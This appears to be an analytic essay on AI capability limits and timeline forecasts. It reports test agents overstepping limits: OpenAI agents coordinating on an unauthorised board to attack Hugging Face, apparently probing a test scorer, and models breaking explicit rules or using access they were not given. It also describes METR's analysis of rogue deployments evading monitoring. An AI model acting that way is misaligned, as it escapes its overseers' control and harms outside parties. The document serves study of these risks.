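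Defenders can also retry. Suppose a company's software has ten weaknesses, and an AI scan finds each one 90% of the time. One scan finds all ten only 35% of the time, but two independent scans find them all 90% of the time. A failed scan does the company little harm, just as a failed attack may do little harm to the attacker. The company still has to repair the weaknesses it finds, and Haigh wants organisations to do this within hours. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defence isn't mature enough to rely on.

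It is harder to tell from individual incidents what AI contributed. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, appeared to have involved AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding, and the government has not named the tools. The attack disrupted online services but not regular payments. Unless we know what the AI did, we can't tell whether the attackers would have succeeded without it.

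### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published an independent investigation.

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were probably trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

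The agents coordinated without any change to their weights. Once one agent posted a discovery, any other agent that read the board had it in its context window, so the board worked as a shared memory. A shared memory can make a large group much more capable than its members. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a useful discovery, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them will. Without a board, only the agent that made the discovery can use it.

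The incident shows that hundreds of current agents can organise themselves in a way their developer didn't intend, and that the result can harm an outside company. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens. Some of the 700 agents may only have repeated what others had already done, without contributing anything useful.

It also leaves open how long such a group could stay hidden. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. That delay would give an agent enough time if it could do its damage in an afternoon, but not if it needed months.

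### Starting and sustaining an unauthorised operation

METR had already examined whether agents inside AI companies could run an operation of their own in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. Unlike Anthropic's later redactions, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that the report identifies.

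METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines rogue deployments, which are groups of agents that run autonomously without people knowing. According to the report, the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. METR did not think they could sustain it against a serious investigation, because they lacked the necessary strategic judgment and reliability. That last point comes from *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter that otherwise stresses the danger, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the agents' weaknesses.

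An agent may need only one success to start such an operation, but to sustain it, the agent must avoid every mistake that would reveal it. If it has a 2% chance of making such a mistake each day, it has only a 16% chance of lasting 90 days. Investigators can also act on the first clue, so the agent can't abandon its failed attempts as a criminal with a disposable account can. Unreliability therefore offers some protection, but only if somebody is monitoring for these mistakes. The newsletter adds that the companies' monitoring had weaknesses an agent could exploit.

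This reassurance applies to the models of early 2026. METR warned that the agents' means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly in the following months. The Hugging Face attack came four months later, and the perfect results on Zero Energy came in November. Both weaken any argument that relies on agents being unable to coordinate or finish a long attack, though neither tests whether an agent can withstand a determined investigation.

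### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Making biological weapons requires physical work, and a failed attempt can use up days and scarce materials. An AI model can give instructions, but a person has to handle the samples and notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with such work.

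The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. This is much better evidence than a model's score on written biology questions, because the researchers assigned people at random and measured what they could do in the laboratory.

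However, this result is very uncertain. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group succeeded, so one more success with AI would have made the rates practically equal. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous benefit, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

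The results on individual tasks suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made no difference or reduced the chance of success.

The trial also used old models, since it ran from June to August 2025, before any of the systems that solved Zero Energy existed. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, although OpenAI now rates its newest models High in biology. Better models could give clearer instructions and interpret photographs of failed experiments, which might help most with the mistakes that stop beginners. But they could make little difference if the main obstacle is manual skill. Another trial could show which is true,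 but the completion rate was so low that detecting even a doubling would require several hundred participants.

The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists. They already have the manual skill and could ignore bad advice that would mislead a beginner, so the models' unreliability would hinder them less.

### When unreliability causes the harm

Unreliability is a weakness in an attacker or in an agent doing something forbidden. But an agent with a legitimate job can also do harm by failing at it, as did the coding assistant that deleted a live database and the agent that published a secret key.

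The number of such accidents depends on how much work agents do as well as how often they fail. If one job in 10,000 ends in a destructive mistake, a company that runs 1,000 jobs a day can expect one such mistake about every ten days, and a company that runs 50,000 can expect five a day. Agent working time per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. The accident rate per hour of agent work would have to fall by the same factor to keep the number of accidents per researcher constant. A more capable agent may also have wider permissions, so each mistake can do more damage.

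Agents sometimes misread instructions, but they also break clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five tried to get around the rules, sometimes by taking actions that the instructions explicitly prohibited. This is another reason to keep safeguards outside the agent's control.

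A capable agent can also make people's mistakes more serious. AISI's set-up error gave the Astra models internal access they were not meant to have, and they used it. AISI had disconnected the whole simulation from the internet, so the error affected a test result but no real company.

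## How forecasts treat the limits

A timeline model turns assumptions about AI progress into a date for a milestone, such as the automation of all programming. A limit can push the date back by adding to the progress still needed or by slowing the pace. The best-known models come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In November 2026 the group forecast that AI would probably be able to replace every human AI researcher in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

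### From a task length to a date

The group's models begin with coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To put a date on it, a forecaster can start from METR's time horizon, decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and count the doublings in between:

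months left = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in early 2026. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about nine more times (log₂(2,000/4) ≈ 9). At four months per doubling, that would take about three years, putting the milestone in early 2029.

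The update cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The doubling time matters more, because at METR's original estimate of seven months, the same nine doublings would take until mid-2031.

Each doubling of the horizon may also take less time than the last, because an agent that learns to catch and repair its own mistakes might be able to handle a task of almost any length. If each takes 10% less time, nine doublings take about 25 months instead of 36, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call disagreement about this a huge weakness of the method. They add that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

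Part of that uncertainty comes from the gap between benchmarks and real work. If agents' horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, as Naam calculates for OpenAI, a forecaster has to add five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, and more if the gap is growing. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, by the rough estimate from the company's records. At that pace, going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours would take about 25 years. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take a little over four years. Neither figure is a good forecast, but the difference between them shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of data.

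In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore began to prefer another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They subtract one from uplift so that engineers who get no help count as zero, estimate how quickly the result is doubling, and extend the trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. For example, Anthropic's staff reported their productivity multiplier rising from about six to about 12 within a few months, so uplift minus one rose from about 5 to about 11, just over one doubling. This method does not depend on task length, but it does depend on self-reports, and METR considers Anthropic's very weak evidence.

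### Research judgment and feedback

When AI can do all the programming, someone still has to choose which experiments to run. The AI Futures model treats skill at choosing experiments, which forecasters call research taste, as the next thing to automate. Taste matters because experiments use scarce computing power. If 30% of one researcher's experiments are useful and 20% of another's are, the first gets 50% more useful results from the same processors.

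The model also includes feedback from AI-assisted research. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into an AI model, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for a given result counts as a doubling of computing power. If agents help researchers find such algorithms sooner, effective compute grows faster and every later milestone arrives earlier. If that help made all progress 1.5 times as fast on average, the three years in the example would become two.

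The group has revised its forecasts several times because it changed its estimate of how strong this feedback is. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, had AI agents automating coding and AI research by 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. He attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The group attributed it in significant part to having become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since cast doubt on that assumption.

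METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) tests how much these details matter by using a simplified version of the AI Futures model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and most simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Extremely powerful AI could therefore arrive in the 2030s even without the full coding automation and superhuman taste that drive the AI Futures model. The note came out nine months before METR's assessment, so its assumptions may now be too conservative.

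### How a bottleneck limits the total speed-up

Suppose AI makes a share f of research s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work (f = 0.8) 12 times as fast (s = 12), research as a whole becomes 3.75 times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 26.7: 20 for the work AI doesn't speed up and 6.7 for the rest. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 days would remain, so research could never become more than five times as fast.

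The table shows how the result changes with other values.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20 |

The twelvefold figure comes from The Indian Express's account of the polls at Anthropic, but the 80% is only an illustration. If the twelvefold figure were right and AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, f would be about 45%. This estimate is also weak because it relies on the same polls.

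Better evidence would come from records of where research projects spend their time, including time spent waiting for processors, training runs and decisions. Those records would have to describe the work before AI sped it up. After the speed-up in the 100-day example, AI-assisted work takes only 6.7 of 26.7 days, or 25%. A forecaster who used 25% as f would calculate a speed-up of 1.3 instead of 3.75.

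The formula also treats the remaining work as fixed. Agents with better judgment could reduce that work by choosing experiments that need less computing power, while careless agents could increase it by producing more results for people to check. The formula does explain why forecasters care so much about research taste. As long as people have to make every important choice, their time limits the speed of the whole process, and automating those choices removes that limit.

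### Why some forecasts moved to 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI. All the contributing forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

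METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. From it, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the milestone's date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
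| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's measured levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on measurements from one company. Some also depend on the shape assumed for the growth curve. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches 92% in February 2027. A person still supervises the tasks that Claude "leads", so even 100% would not mean that the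 company could do without people.

The February 2027 estimate may depend on overestimating AI's research taste. In the typical simulation that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research taste already equalled a median human researcher's in September 2026. The controlled trials suggest that it was lower, at least for open-ended questions. If Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from faster coding, the simulations overestimate AI's judgment, and their date is probably too early. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

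In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that research taste is the main obstacle and that forecasts should move earlier, but he thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 unless someone slows development.

### Forecasters who expect slower progress

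Naam treats reliability as the decisive limit. Influential forecasts imply that by 2027 agents will complete tasks that take people years, while OpenAI's agents are dependable only on very short tasks. This gap is a strong objection to forecasts about work in general, but a weaker one to forecasts about AI research, where people can throw away failed experiments. However, a company without human researchers would need AI to recognise the bad experiments, and AI reviewers have not yet shown they can do this well.

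Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a much wider range of dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He says it could be delayed if notes are a poor substitute for real memory, or if a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress more than he expects. He also separates what AI could do from what employers use it for, and gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival.

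The table compares these forecasts.

| Forecaster | Published | Milestone | Forecast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Research judgment |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Replaces human AI researchers | Under 50% in 2027 | Research judgment |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | Automates over 99% of AI research and development | Median late 2032 | Growth in compute and algorithms |
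| Alexander | Undated | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Memory and computing power |

Part of the gap between the dates is due to forecasters using different milestones. For example, an AI system could run all of Anthropic's experiments and still be unable to manage a hospital ward. Response time hardly affects any of these dates, because most research and office work doesn't require immediate answers.

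Two other sceptical forecasts raise objections that still apply to messy work, but they predate the systems that now do much of the laboratories' coding. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected. It quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described the bottleneck as "Actually making it work." In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quoted the risk specialist Malcolm Murray, who said many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

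A forecast is more informative if it separates the arrival of a capability from its effects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that did this. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) estimated the chance of a more than threefold acceleration if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Someone who expects AI to reach that standard could still give a low estimate, for example because experiments would have to wait for processors.

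### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If AI has already doubled the pace of its own improvement, that should produce better AI, which should raise the pace again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

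A calculation shows how compounding could act so quickly. If a "year's worth" is the progress made in a year at the old pace, and progress now runs at twice that pace and doubles in speed with every further year's worth, the next year's worth takes six months, the one after takes three, then one and a half, and so on. The total stays below 12 months, however many years' worth are added. If it takes two years' worth of progress to double the pace, the total stays below 24 months.

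Such a series can't continue forever in reality, and it may not even start. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The question is whether this loop can accelerate without more computing power.

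Suppose one improvement in AI raises total research effort by a factor of 1.5, while the next improvement of the same size takes 1.2 times as much work. The next improvement then takes 1.2/1.5, or 80%, as long, and progress speeds up. But if the additional AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for processors, total effort might rise by a factor of only 1.1. The next improvement would then take about 9% longer than the last, and progress would slow down even though AI did all the research.

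METR's assessment led Davidson to think that better AI adds much more research labour than he had expected. He also now thinks that research effort improves AI somewhat more than he had believed, because some recent progress came from methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made AI easier to improve.

He changed his mind least about whether labour can grow without running short of computing power. The twofold acceleration rules out the most pessimistic views he has heard from economists, but a shortage could still appear at three or five times the old pace. Processors already seem scarce at OpenAI. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers with a fixed supply of processors might never discover them.

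METR tentatively found no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, which Davidson counts as evidence against this last possibility. Even so, full automation of AI research could arrive soon without setting off runaway progress.

### Whether continual learning could cause a jump

The lack of continual learning delays automation in any job that depends on experience with particular customers, colleagues or equipment. Dwarkesh Patel has also argued that removing this obstacle could cause a sudden jump, because many copies of a model could pool what they learn.

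A new employee who takes six months to become useful needs about 1,000 hours of experience. A thousand copies of a model collect that much in one hour. If the developer could combine all their lessons in one set of weights, every copy would have them, including new ones, whereas each new human employee has to learn most of the job again.

There are good reasons to expect something less dramatic:

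- Much of the experience would overlap. A thousand copies on their first day mostly learn the same first-day lessons. Pooling helps with rare problems, but it can't speed up feedback that takes a year to arrive, such as whether a new manager was a good choice.
- Combining the lessons is difficult, because of forgetting and the weak results of model merging. A developer could mix all the experience in one large round of training, but that is close to what developers do now.
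- Mistakes would spread as well. A false lesson from one office could reach every customer, and many customers would refuse to share confidential work.
- The ability may arrive gradually. Agents already share notes, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on their message board, and frontier models have begun to improve a little with practice at Earthborne Rangers.

The most persuasive objection to a jump across the whole economy is that this ability would arrive gradually. A smaller jump is plausible in work such as technical support, where thousands of copies of an AI system would handle similar cases and receive feedback within minutes on whether their answers had worked.

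The possibility of a jump should also change how people state their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that good continual learning arrives in 2028 and automates a job almost immediately, and a 50% chance that it arrives in 2036. The average date is 2032, a year in which the forecaster expects nothing special to happen. The two dates and their probabilities would be much more useful than the average to anyone making plans.

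### Two expectations that missed

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explains that this might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. Long tasks were more difficult than the arguments implied, or at least the difficulty was taking longer to overcome.

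Greenblatt later erred in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, because agents had succeeded on very large software projects. According to Mowshowitz, he still expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. If METR is right, the factor had reached 1.7 by October, so he had overestimated how much the remaining need for people would slow research.

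It may be too early to judge the second miss. METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only a factor of 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, well within Greenblatt's range. The verdict on *AI 2027* has already reversed once. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, reported that by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the research uplift the scenario had predicted for that point. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.
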